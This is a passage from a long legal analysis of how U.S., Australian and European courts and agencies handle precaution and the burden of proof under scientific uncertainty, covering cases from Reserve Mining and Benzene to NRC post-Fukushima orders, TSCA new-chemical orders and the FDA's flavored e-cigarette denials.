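An agency that has followed a lawful procedure must still support the standard it adopts. The Hawaii commission's prudent avoidance policy cost Hawaiian Electric little or nothing, so the company had no reason to challenge the evidence behind it. Federal courts considered more expensive precautions in four cases between 1975 and 1983. *Reserve Mining* was a lawsuit against one iron-ore plant. In *Ethyl*, *Benzene* and *Baltimore Gas*, the courts reviewed general rules, although the *Baltimore Gas* rule was meant to settle a question for individual reactor licenses.

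### Asbestos fibers in Lake Superior

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior under a state permit it had held since 1947. The federal government sued in 1972 over water pollution, and three states and several environmental groups joined it. In June 1973 the dispute turned to health, because the waste contained fibers very similar to amosite, a form of asbestos. The fibers escaped into the air and entered the lake, where Duluth drew its drinking water. After a trial of 139 days, the judge ordered the plant to close at once.

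Workers who inhaled a lot of asbestos dust clearly suffered more cancer. But nobody could measure how much the residents were breathing or knew whether swallowing the fibers did any harm. Researchers compared tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years with tissue from Houston, and found virtually no fibers from the plant. The plaintiffs' main medical witness had said beforehand that such a result would persuade him there was no danger so far. The plaintiffs then argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive. The court's own expert, Dr. Arnold Brown, said that as a scientist he could not predict that anyone would get cancer, but as a physician he thought that a known human carcinogen should not be in the air or the water.

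In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit upheld the order to stop the discharges but gave the company time to comply. The judges accepted that harm was not more likely than not, but they found "a reasonable medical concern for the public health" and held that this was enough under a water pollution statute aimed at discharges "endangering" people's health. They also held that the trial judge had abused his discretion by closing the plant immediately, because the danger was not imminent, the plant employed more than 3,000 people, and the company had offered to spend $243 million on moving the waste to land and cleaning up its air emissions. If Minnesota and the company could not agree on a site, the company would have a year to phase out the plant.

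The same weak evidence therefore justified a slow remedy but not a sudden one. The sum was far larger than prudent avoidance would allow, which suggests that a grave enough harm can justify an expensive precaution against an unproven risk. But the unproven risk did not have to justify the whole order, because the company had volunteered the money and its plant was also violating ordinary state air pollution rules.

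The court also used its power to issue injunctions to set a limit for this one plant. It told the company to reduce the fibers in Silver Bay's air to a level that was not medically significant, and suggested the level normally found in a city such as St. Paul. No regulation contained that limit. The court held that Minnesota's asbestos regulation did not cover iron ore, and the EPA had only said that it intended to propose a regulation that would. The court let either side ask for a different timetable if new science changed the assessment of the hazard.

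The dispute over a site continued. According to Resources' *Another Round in the Taconite Dispute*, the appeals court later upheld an order to close the plant by July 7, 1977, unless the parties found a suitable site on land, and it assessed $1 million in fines and costs. In January 1977, a state trial court ordered Minnesota's agencies to issue permits for the company's preferred site, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *Reserve Mining Co. v. Herbst* (1977). The dumping in the lake ended in 1980.

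### Lead in gasoline

The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency proposed limits on lead in gasoline in 1972 and issued a final rule in November 1973 that required refiners to cut the lead in their gasoline to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. Refiners and manufacturers of lead additives sued, and two judges on a panel of three struck down the rule because they found the case against lead emissions "speculative and inconclusive".

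In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reinstated the rule by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented from the panel's decision, wrote for the majority. He reasoned that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, so the harm need not occur, just as a town endangered by a hurricane may escape damage. Another section of the same Act required the EPA to find an "adverse effect" before it listed a pollutant, so Congress had apparently required less evidence by using the word "endanger".

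The Ethyl Corporation argued that the harm had to be at least probable. Wright replied that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a regulator may act on a small chance of a great harm or a larger chance of a lesser one. He described the risk needed to justify regulation as inversely proportional to the harm. Taken literally, this means that an agency that would act on a 1 percent chance of poisoning 100 children should also act on a 0.01 percent chance of poisoning 10,000, since the expected number is one child in both cases. Wright did not do this calculation or say how much expected harm was enough. He also allowed for dread, comparing lead poisoning with cancer as a "fright-laden" harm.

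Lead raised a further difficulty because people absorb it from food, old paint and air, and researchers could not isolate the effect of any one source. Ethyl argued that the EPA could regulate emissions from gasoline only if they were dangerous by themselves. Wright gave a hypothetical in which air adds 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a person's blood and food adds another 30. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but 60 would be. On Ethyl's reading, the EPA could never regulate the emissions, however dangerous the total. The court let the agency restrict lead in gasoline because gasoline was a significant source that was easy to reduce.

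Because the statute was precautionary and the evidence uncertain, the court did not require "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The EPA could rely on trends, imperfect data and suspected relationships, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". It had to give adequate reasons for its judgments about policy and risk, but it did not have to make "findings" of the sort "familiar from the world of adjudication".

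An agency that imposes a precaution in a contested case normally has to make findings. It can limit them to facts it can prove, such as a power line's distance from a school and the price of a detour, and give reasons for the rest of its decision.

*Reserve Mining* and *Ethyl* are not fully independent of each other. In *Ethyl*, Wright cited the Eighth Circuit's decision as directly on point, but that court had drawn on his own earlier dissent to interpret "endangering". Congress provided better confirmation in 1977, when it rewrote the Clean Air Act's health provisions to cover pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people.

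### Benzene and significant risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates hazards at work, had limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm) since 1971. In 1978 it lowered the limit to 1 ppm. By then there was strong evidence that high exposures to benzene caused leukemia. For exposures at or below 10 ppm, OSHA had one study suggesting an increased risk, in which Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers when 0.2 were expected. The researchers did not regard this as proof, because all three workers had probably handled other suspected carcinogens.

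OSHA relied mainly on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under this policy, it presumed that no exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and then set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It therefore did not need to ask whether 10 ppm was dangerous, and its notice did not invite comments on the question. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require $266 million in capital investment and reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that the limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years.

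The Supreme Court set the new limit aside in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* case. Justice John Paul Stevens noted that the statute defined a standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, so OSHA had to find that the existing limit left a significant risk that a stricter one would reduce. He wrote that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant, he reasoned, but a reasonable person might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors.

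Justice Stevens wrote that the requirement to find a significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or approach scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also order medical tests for workers exposed below the limit and use the results to check whether the limit was right.

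Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. If one death in a thousand is significant, OSHA must show that the risk is probably at least that large, not that a worker will probably get leukemia. The evidence on drinking water in *Reserve Mining* would have had trouble meeting even this test, because the Eighth Circuit called the probability of harm low and could not translate it into a prediction.

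Only three Justices joined the passage on the burden of proof. Justice Powell did not, though he agreed that OSHA needed a finding of significant risk. Justice Rehnquist provided the fifth vote because he thought Congress had given the agency too much legislative power, and four Justices dissented. A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing" and a major setback for the agency. The setback was temporary for benzene, since OSHA adopted the same 1 ppm limit in 1987 after estimating the risk.

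OSHA still had to show a significant risk after 1981, when the Supreme Court upheld most of its limits on cotton dust and held that it did not also have to weigh costs against benefits. According to a Justice Department brief, OSHA then declined to lower exposure in the cottonseed industry because it lacked enough evidence of a significant risk. The medical experts had all recommended monitoring the workers' health, partly to collect the missing evidence.

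### A general answer for every reactor license

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors one at a time, and federal law requires it to consider the environmental effects of each. Every reactor produces waste that will stay dangerous for a very long time. The agency adopted a table of environmental effects for its licensing boards that assumed nothing would escape once the waste was sealed in underground salt. It admitted that water might get in after an earthquake fault shifted, a meteor struck or people dug into the site, and it described the evidence that it would find a suitable site as "tentative but favorable". But it did not let the boards weigh these doubts in individual cases, because they were the same for every plant.

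The Supreme Court upheld this approach in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), with all eight participating Justices agreeing. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the assumption served a limited purpose and that the table deliberately overstated other releases, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases would escape before the site was sealed. She added that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

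Agencies often cite that sentence to defend precautions, but here it protected an optimistic assumption from opponents who wanted more caution. Courts defer to the agency's judgment whether or not it favors caution, so a commission that finds the evidence on power-line fields too doubtful to act on can cite the sentence as readily as one that orders a line rerouted. The opponents had also not challenged the agency's view that safe storage was probable, so the Court did not have to test it closely. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit set aside a related finding because the agency had not examined what would happen if the country never built a permanent repository. The United States still has none for spent fuel from commercial reactors.

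Regulators save time by settling a shared uncertainty once and leaving local facts to each license, and California's 4 percent benchmark for power lines does something similar. This disadvantages people who live near a proposed plant, because they cannot reopen the shared question at their own hearing and may not have known about the rulemaking.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

Setting a standard and deciding a license differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. In formal proceedings, the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden on the proponent of a rule or order unless a statute provides otherwise, and Stevens cited that provision in *Benzene*. The proponent is the agency when it wants a stricter limit and the company when it wants a license. If nobody has studied a chemical, OSHA cannot show that workers need protection from it, but a company also cannot pass the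 Food and Drug Administration's premarket test to sell it as a drug.

The burden of proof alone decides the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. Suppose the evidence supports a 40 percent probability that a product poses a significant risk. An agency that must show the risk is more likely than not will fail. A company that must show the product is more likely than not safe will succeed, because the probability of safety is 60 percent. Licensing statutes often require more, such as a reasonable assurance of safety. If that meant 90 percent certainty, the company would fail too. Whichever side had the burden would then lose whenever the probability of a significant risk was between 10 and 50 percent. No court uses such exact figures, but the example shows why the standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden.

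Agencies cannot always decide on their own to resolve doubt in favor of safety. The Department of Labor used to award benefits to coal miners claiming lung disease when the evidence for and against their claims was evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court rejected this practice because the proponent of an order must persuade the agency, and evenly balanced evidence does not meet that burden.

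Congress can shift the burden of proof to industry, and the *Benzene* plurality noted that it had done so for some toxic substances. Courts have sometimes shifted part of it too. When the Second Circuit upheld a strict limit on vinyl chloride in 1975, the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* observed that the court had in effect made industry prove that the limit was unattainable. That burden concerned whether companies could comply, whereas in *Benzene* OSHA lost when it tried to make industry prove that low exposures were safe.

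Acting case by case does not by itself put the burden of proof on the company. The government had to make its case against Reserve Mining because it was trying to stop an existing plant. In licensing, the applicant bears the burden because it needs permission before it can start. It is less clear who bears the burden when an agency grants a license but adds a costly condition. The company can argue that the agency is the proponent of the condition, and the agency can answer that the company never showed the project was acceptable without it. The wording of the statute usually matters most.

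The outcome also depends on what the applicant has to prove. Hawaii's procedure act puts the burden of proof on the party that started the proceeding, which in the Waiau case was Hawaiian Electric. The company won despite inconclusive health evidence because it had to show that its line was reasonable, not that the fields were harmless. A statute that required proof of safety might have stopped the line on the same evidence.

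This arrangement tends to protect products already in use. An old chemical stays on the market until an agency proves it dangerous, while a new and possibly safer one has to wait until its maker proves it safe. The main argument for the arrangement is that the applicant usually knows the product best and can pay for studies. Keeping a hazard off the market is also generally cheaper than removing it once people depend on it.

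### An ordered test for a mobile-phone tower

An Australian judge has given one of the clearest accounts of how to apply precaution in an individual case. Telstra, a telephone company, wanted to put mobile-phone antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a suburb of Sydney. Residents feared the radiation, and the local council refused consent. In *Telstra Corporation Ltd v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court decided the application afresh. The state's planning law incorporated the precautionary principle, and he turned it into a sequence of questions:

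1. Is there a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage? Public fear is not enough without some scientific basis.
2. Is there considerable scientific uncertainty about that damage? If there is not, the decision-maker should use ordinary measures to prevent the harm.
3. If the answer to both is yes, can the developer show that the threat does not exist or is negligible? Until it does, the decision-maker should assume that the threat is real.
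4. Which measures are proportionate to the threat? They may include a margin for error or a gradual start with monitoring, but they should not aim for zero risk.

Telstra won on the first question, whether there was a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Preston found none because the expected exposure was far below the limit in the Australian safety standard, and he approved the antennas.

The burden of proof moves to the developer only after someone has shown a plausible and serious threat. This is a compromise between *Benzene*, where the agency carried the burden throughout, and a licensing statute that puts it on the applicant from the start. Although the court set this test in a single case, it gives the next applicant a fair idea of what to prove. But requiring a serious threat to be shown first may screen out hazards that scientists have barely studied, because nobody can yet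 show that they are serious. Preston could judge the threat with some confidence because a national body had already written an exposure standard, while Hawaii's commission had no such standard for power lines.

### Withdrawing a license already granted

European courts have dealt with a situation that falls between a new application and a general rule, where authorities begin to doubt a product that is already licensed. In March 2000 the European Commission ordered member states to withdraw their authorizations for several appetite suppressants, including amfepramone. It had reviewed these drugs in 1996 and allowed them to stay on the market for short-term use. Artegodan and other manufacturers sued, and in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002) the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals.

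The court described precaution as a general principle of EU law that puts public health ahead of economic interests. It explained that a manufacturer has to prove a drug safe and effective to get an authorization, but the authority bears the burden of proof if it wants to withdraw it. The authority needs solid and convincing evidence that reasonably raises doubts about the drug's safety or effectiveness, but it does not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty.

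The Commission failed this fairly modest test because it had no important new data. Medical opinion had shifted toward judging obesity drugs by their long-term effects, and the Commission had applied this new criterion to much the same evidence as in 1996. The court held that a change of criterion could justify a withdrawal only if new scientific data supported the change. Otherwise a company could lose its license without anyone learning anything new about its product.

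The court had also decided that the Commission lacked the power to order these withdrawals. On appeal, the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2003 without examining the evidence. It therefore never approved the lower court's reasoning on precaution in this case, although that reasoning remains a useful guide. The Eighth Circuit had reached a compatible result in *Reserve Mining*. The company had a federal permit based only on whether its waste would obstruct shipping, and the court held that this did not allow the company to continue once a possible health hazard was discovered.

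### What *Loper Bright* changed

*Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes, arose when fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the section of the Administrative Procedure Act that requires courts to decide all questions of law, and noted that it also requires deference to agencies on policy and facts. Earlier decisions that upheld agency readings under the old approach remain precedents.

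In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's view of what "will endanger" meant, then asked whether the evidence gave the agency a rational basis for its conclusion about lead. After *Loper Bright*, the judges would have to interpret the words themselves. They might well agree with Wright, who also relied on the plain meaning, but without deference a court that divided five to four could easily have gone the other way. Their review of the evidence would be much the same. *Loper Bright* has little effect on *Benzene*, where the Justices interpreted OSHA's statute for themselves, or on *Baltimore Gas*, which concerned a scientific prediction.

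Some questions are partly legal and partly scientific. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in *Loper Bright*, gave the example of deciding when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein under a drug statute. Whether a risk is "significant" is a similar question. Judges can decide how large a risk the word generally implies, but they need the agency's scientists to estimate the risk from a particular exposure.

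How cautious an agency may be is a question of law. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), a year before *Loper Bright*, the D.C. Circuit rejected an agency's practice of giving endangered whales the benefit of the doubt when it estimated the harm from lobster fishing. The court held that the agency could not substitute worst-case assumptions for the statute's standard of what was likely.

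Two Supreme Court decisions from 2025 show both kinds of review. In *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA*, the Court interpreted the Clean Water Act without deferring to the agency. It held that a discharge permit may not simply make a city responsible for the quality of the water that receives its sewage, and that the EPA must specify what the city has to do. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Court upheld an agency's environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah. Justice Brett Kavanaugh quoted *Baltimore Gas* in saying that courts should be "most deferential" to agencies' predictive and scientific judgments, and told lower courts not to manage the details of such reviews.

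The word "endanger" is in dispute again. The EPA found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that finding in 2012 on a precautionary reading of the Clean Air Act. In February 2026 the agency repealed the finding, arguing chiefly that the Act does not authorize it to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. Opponents challenged the repeal in the same court. Because the EPA based its case on the meaning of the statute, it cannot rely on the deference that courts give to scientific predictions under *Baltimore Gas*.

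## Licenses that set safety conditions one applicant at a time

Three federal agencies routinely impose precautions through individual orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attaches safety conditions to reactor licenses, the EPA restricts new chemicals that lack adequate testing, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new tobacco products companies may sell. The NRC and the EPA often follow their orders with a general rule. Without writing a rule on flavors, the FDA refused more than a million applications to sell flavored e-cigarettes, and the manufacturers' challenge reached the Supreme Court.

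### Radioactive releases at Peach Bottom

Nuclear reactors release small amounts of radioactive material into the air and water during normal operation. In December 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted regulations requiring reactor owners to keep these releases "as low as practicable". Practicability depended on the state of technology, the cost of improvements, their benefits to public health and safety, and the use of atomic energy in the public interest. The agency already had fixed dose limits, and the NRC later wrote that any harm at those levels would be too rare for existing methods to detect. Requiring lower releases was therefore a precaution much like prudent avoidance.

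The regulations gave no number, so the agency set one in an interim guide. A site's releases of radioactive iodine would be low enough if they gave no one's thyroid a radiation dose of more than 15 millirems a year. The calculation assumed a one-year-old child who drank a liter of milk a day from cows on the pasture nearest the plant. The agency relied on this guide when it licensed Peach Bottom Unit 2, a large reactor in Pennsylvania about 38 miles from Baltimore.

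Opponents of the license partly won in the D.C. Circuit's *York Committee for a Safe Environment v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). Judge Wright, who wrote the *Ethyl* opinion a few months later, reasoned that technology and the national interest in atomic energy might be the same for every reactor at a given time, but costs and health effects would differ. No single number could therefore satisfy the definition in every case. The guide could not change this, because it did not have the force of a regulation. The neighbors at Peach Bottom objected that the agency was using guidance to demand less than its regulation did, whereas the companies in *Appalachian Power* objected that an agency was using it to demand more.

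The court sent the case back so that the agency could compare the costs and benefits of further controls at this plant. It let the reactor keep running in the meantime because its releases were low. It also criticized the agency for requiring opponents to show that more equipment was practicable once an applicant had met the guide. Only the company and the agency's staff had the information for that calculation.

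The Atomic Energy Commission lost *York Committee* because its rule called for individual weighing and its licensing decision skipped that step. The court was interpreting one agency's regulation, so the case does not establish that every license needs an individual analysis. In *Baltimore Gas*, the NRC could apply one assumption about nuclear waste to every reactor because it had adopted the assumption by rule.

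By the time of the ruling, the NRC had finished a rulemaking on the numerical guides. According to the NRC's *Numerical Guides for Design Objectives and Limiting Conditions for Operation*, the agency proposed them in June 1971 and began a public hearing the following January. It then paused for more than a year to prepare an environmental impact statement. The hearing took about 25 days and produced 4,172 pages of transcript. Based on the evidence, the agency loosened its proposed thyroid figure from 5 millirems per site to 15 per reactor, because the lower figure was not practicable for doses through milk. Peach Bottom, with two reactors, could have released twice as much iodine under the new figure as under the old guide.

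But an applicant also had to install every proven control that cost less per year than the value of the radiation dose it prevented among people within 50 miles. That dose was measured in man-rem, which add up the doses of everyone in a group. Published estimates of the value of preventing one man-rem ranged from about $10 to $980. The NRC chose $1,000 as an interim figure and let applicants argue for less. At $1,000, a proven filter that spared 100,000 people one millirem each per year would prevent 100 man-rem a year, so the utility would have to install it if it cost less than $100,000 a year.

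This resembles the fee the Carnegie Mellon group later proposed for power lines, because the amount a utility must spend rises with the number of people nearby. The rule settled how much a precaution was worth, so each license hearing could concentrate on which equipment met the test at that site.

### Orders to every reactor after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. Operators could no longer cool three reactors, and the fuel inside them was damaged. In July, an NRC task force reported that American plants posed no imminent risk but recommended improvements. On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued orders that changed the license of every power reactor in the United States.

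The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) required each plant to be able to keep its reactors and spent fuel pools cool after losing power and normal access to cooling water, even if every reactor on the site was affected at once. A plant would use installed equipment first, then portable equipment stored on site, and finally supplies from elsewhere that could sustain cooling indefinitely.

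The legal standard came from the NRC's Backfit Rule, which protects owners from new demands on plants that the agency has already approved. The agency must normally analyze a new requirement and show that it would substantially increase protection at a justified cost. The NRC invoked the rule's exception for requirements necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, so it did not have to do this analysis or justify the equipment's cost.

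The order also acknowledged that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that the plants could safely keep operating, even though they lacked equipment that adequate protection required. The NRC explained that meeting its existing regulations creates only a presumption of adequate protection, and new information can show that a plant needs more. The order took effect immediately, but because an accident was unlikely, owners had until February 2013 to submit a plan and until the end of 2016 at the latest to finish the work. The Eighth Circuit had made a similar compromise in *Reserve Mining*.

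In a narrower companion order, the NRC (2012) required plants to install instruments that could report the water level in spent fuel pools remotely. During the accident, responders could not tell how much water remained in the pools, and they diverted helicopters and water cannons to refill them because they feared one had boiled dry. Later analysis found that the water in that pool had never dropped below the top of the fuel. The agency described the instruments as a "substantial increase" in protection, not as necessary for adequate protection. An order on that basis would normally have required a full backfit analysis, but the agency lacked the information to complete one. It exempted the order from its own backfit rule, a step it called highly exceptional.

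The exemption would have been easier to challenge in court, since courts usually expect an agency to follow its regulations or amend them. But the owners had little reason to sue. The industry's trade group had proposed the portable-equipment strategy in December 2011, and the NRC cited broad support for acting quickly. A company still had 20 days to ask for a hearing, and it could also ask the presiding officer to suspend the order's immediate effect if the order rested on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The only issue at a hearing would be whether to sustain the order, so a neighbor who thought it too weak could hardly use one to get stricter requirements.

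An order addressed to every reactor owner looks much like a rule, and under the Ninth Circuit's original *Ford* test it might have been an abuse of discretion. That objection is weak because the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC set safety standards by rule, regulation or order. The NRC also let owners explain why a requirement was unnecessary or unsafe at their plants, and its officials could relax the conditions for good cause. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company used this procedure for its Perry plant in Ohio in its *Request for Schedule Relief/Relaxation from NRC Order Modifying Licenses* (2015).

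The orders did not bind future applicants, who held no license for the NRC to modify. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) extended the requirements of both orders to them through a new regulation, 10 CFR 50.155. The NRC proposed the rule in November 2015 and received 20 sets of comments. It approved the final version in January 2019 by a vote of three to two, according to Power Magazine, and the rule took effect on September 9, 2019, seven and a half years after the orders. The NRC had originally also wanted to make plants combine their accident guidelines with their existing emergency procedures.

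The NRC estimated that the rule would cost about $110,000 per site, mostly for checking compliance. The figure is low because the agency counted only additional costs, and plants had already bought the equipment under the orders. The mitigation order had not weighed costs. Nobody therefore had a formal occasion to ask whether the whole program was worth its cost, and commenters in 2015 and 2016 were discussing equipment that many plants had already installed. The NRC had followed the same sequence after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion and later turned the order into a regulation.

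### New chemicals that nobody has tested

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) allows the EPA to act on ignorance alone. Under section 5 of the Act, in the current U.S. Code, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The agency reviews the notice and has to reach one of three conclusions before production can begin:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk, so the EPA must restrict it.
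- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, so the company may start.
- The EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or people will make and be exposed to it in large quantities. The EPA must then issue an order under section 5(e).

Before Congress amended the Act in 2016, a company could generally start production if the 90 days passed without any action by the EPA. Now the company must wait for a decision, though it is entitled to a refund of its fee if the EPA misses the deadline.

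A section 5(e) order can prohibit a chemical or limit how companies make, use and dispose of it, to the extent necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. The EPA may not consider cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. In *Benzene*, OSHA lost because it had not shown that a risk was probably significant, but under section 5(e) missing evidence is itself a reason to act. The provision is also stricter than prudent avoidance, which usually rules out expensive measures.

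According to the EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5*, the agency negotiates most of its Section 5 orders with the company that submitted the notice. Typical conditions include protective equipment for workers, exposure limits, restrictions on releases to water, and toxicity tests once production reaches a certain volume. Tying the tests to production volume lets the company begin earning money from the chemical before it pays for an expensive study, and gives the EPA the results before exposure becomes widespread.

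The order binds only the company that submitted the notice. Suppose the EPA lets Company A make a new additive on the condition that none of it reaches rivers, because nobody knows how toxic it is to fish. Once A starts production, the additive goes on the EPA's inventory of existing chemicals and is no longer new. Company B could then make it without notifying anyone and discharge the waste into a river, while A still had to pay to treat its own.

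The EPA prevents this with a significant new use rule. The rule designates certain activities, usually those the order forbids, as significant new uses of the chemical, and anyone planning one must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance. Company B may make the additive without notice if it follows the same restrictions as A, but it must notify the EPA before discharging any into a river. The agency then reviews B's plan individually and may allow it, restrict it or demand more information.

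Congress requires the EPA, within 90 days of issuing a section 5(e) order, either to begin making such a rule or to publish its reasons for declining. The EPA was already using these rules before Congress added the requirement. It created an expedited procedure for them in 1989, and the EPA (1995) described orders on individual companies and rules for all manufacturers as its usual tools for new chemicals. Under the version of the procedure in the EPA's *Notification requirements for new chemical substances subject to section 5(e) orders*, the agency can publish a final rule without proposing it first. The rule takes effect after 60 days unless someone gives notice within 30 days that they want to submit critical comments.

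The EPA often takes longer than that. In August 2018 it proposed rules for 145 chemicals together, and it finished them a year later in *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2019). A competitor could begin a restricted use while a proposal was pending and then argue that the use was no longer new. To prevent this, the EPA usually treats the date of the proposal as the cutoff for deciding whether a use is new.

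Companies rarely fight an order they have negotiated, but the EPA has lost in court when it used its powers under the Act in less ordinary ways. In December 2023 it ordered Inhance Technologies to stop producing PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals, which formed when the company treated plastic containers with fluorine. The Fifth Circuit set the orders aside in March 2024 because it did not accept that a process Inhance had used for about four decades could be a significant new use. Another section of the Act lets the EPA regulate existing chemicals, but only by making a rule.

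Section 4 of the Act lets the EPA obtain testing by rule, order or consent agreement. The D.C. Circuit (2024) explained that the agency must first publish a statement of why it needs the information, even when it uses its explicit power to proceed by order. The court vacated a test order for an industrial solvent because the public record did not contain enough evidence to support it.

### Flavored e-cigarettes

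The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 bars companies from selling a new tobacco product without the FDA's authorization. The FDA must refuse unless the applicant shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency considers the whole population, so it weighs the benefit to smokers who might switch against the risk that other people, especially teenagers, will start. In 2016 it extended the Act to e-cigarettes, which were already on sale. It let most of them stay on the market while the manufacturers prepared applications, which were eventually due in September 2020.

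The FDA began the mass denials in August 2021, and the law firm Wiggin and Dana puts them at more than a million applications. It gave almost the same reason each time. The agency found that sweet and fruity flavors attract teenagers, so an applicant had to show that its flavored product did more than a tobacco-flavored one to help adult smokers quit or cut down. The agency looked for a randomized trial, a study that followed users over time, or similarly reliable evidence, and few applicants had any.

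Manufacturers made two main objections. The first was that the FDA had in effect set a product standard banning flavors without a rule, by refusing one flavored product after another because the same study was missing. A separate section of the Act lets the FDA set standards for what tobacco products may contain, including flavors, but only by notice-and-comment rulemaking. In 2023 a Fifth Circuit panel put the refusal of a menthol e-cigarette made by R.J. Reynolds on hold, partly because it thought the company would probably win on an argument of this kind.

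The argument has some force because the FDA applied a single demand to a whole class of products, and that demand does not appear in the statute. The FDA would probably have needed a rule under New Jersey's *Metromedia* factors. It replies that it asked for evidence and did not prohibit an ingredient, so an applicant with a good enough study could succeed. Its authorization of four menthol products from NJOY in June 2024 supports that reply, although NJOY belonged to the tobacco company Altria. For a small maker of bottled liquids that cannot pay for a trial, an evidence requirement has mostly the same effect as a ban.

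The manufacturers also complained that the FDA had changed its demands after they applied. Earlier FDA guidance had suggested that long-term studies might not be necessary and that the agency would review marketing plans for keeping products away from teenagers. The FDA then refused applications for lack of strong studies, without reading the marketing plans. Two makers of flavored liquids, Triton Distribution (the trade name of Wages and White Lion Investments) and Vapetasia, took this complaint to the Fifth Circuit. In January 2024 the full court ruled for them and accused the agency of a "surprise switcheroo".

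### What the Supreme Court decided in *Wages*

The Supreme Court unanimously vacated the Fifth Circuit's decision on April 2, 2025. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion concerns the change-in-position doctrine, under which a court asks whether an agency changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it acknowledged the change and gave good reasons for it. The Court found that the FDA's refusals were sufficiently consistent with its guidance on three subjects.

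The FDA's guidance had left open the possibility that the agency would accept something less than long-term studies, but it had not committed the agency to accepting any particular kind of weaker evidence. The FDA had also given applicants adequate indications that it would compare their products with others. The manufacturers pointed to a 2020 policy that made flavored cartridges an enforcement priority, and argued that the FDA should have treated their bottled liquids for refillable devices more leniently. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) highlights the Court's answer that a company's expectations about enforcement do not create a serious reliance interest.

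Justice Sonia Sotomayor concurred separately. She thought that the statute itself had told applicants much of what they needed to show.

The Court rejected the companies' claim that the FDA had changed course without justification, but it did not decide whether the FDA could set its evidence requirements in individual cases. As Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* explains, the Court declined to consider the product-standard argument, which concerned whether the Act or the Administrative Procedure Act required rulemaking, because it had not agreed to review that question. The justices recognized that a concern about fair notice lay behind the Fifth Circuit's decision, but they held that two related issues were also not before them: whether the FDA had denied Triton due process and whether the statute was unconstitutionally vague.

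The Supreme Court sent the marketing plan issue back to the Fifth Circuit. The FDA had told applicants that the plans would matter and then had not read them, and the Fifth Circuit had refused to ask whether this affected the outcome. It had relied on *Calcutt*, a 2023 decision applying *Chenery I*, under which a court normally returns a flawed decision to the agency. The Supreme Court thought that the Fifth Circuit had read *Calcutt* too broadly and told it to apply the proper test for harmless error. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the manufacturers, notes in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) that the FDA had refused other companies after reading similar marketing plans. That makes it easier for the agency to argue that its error was harmless. A neighborhood group challenging a utilities commission that skipped part of the evidence would face the same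 argument.

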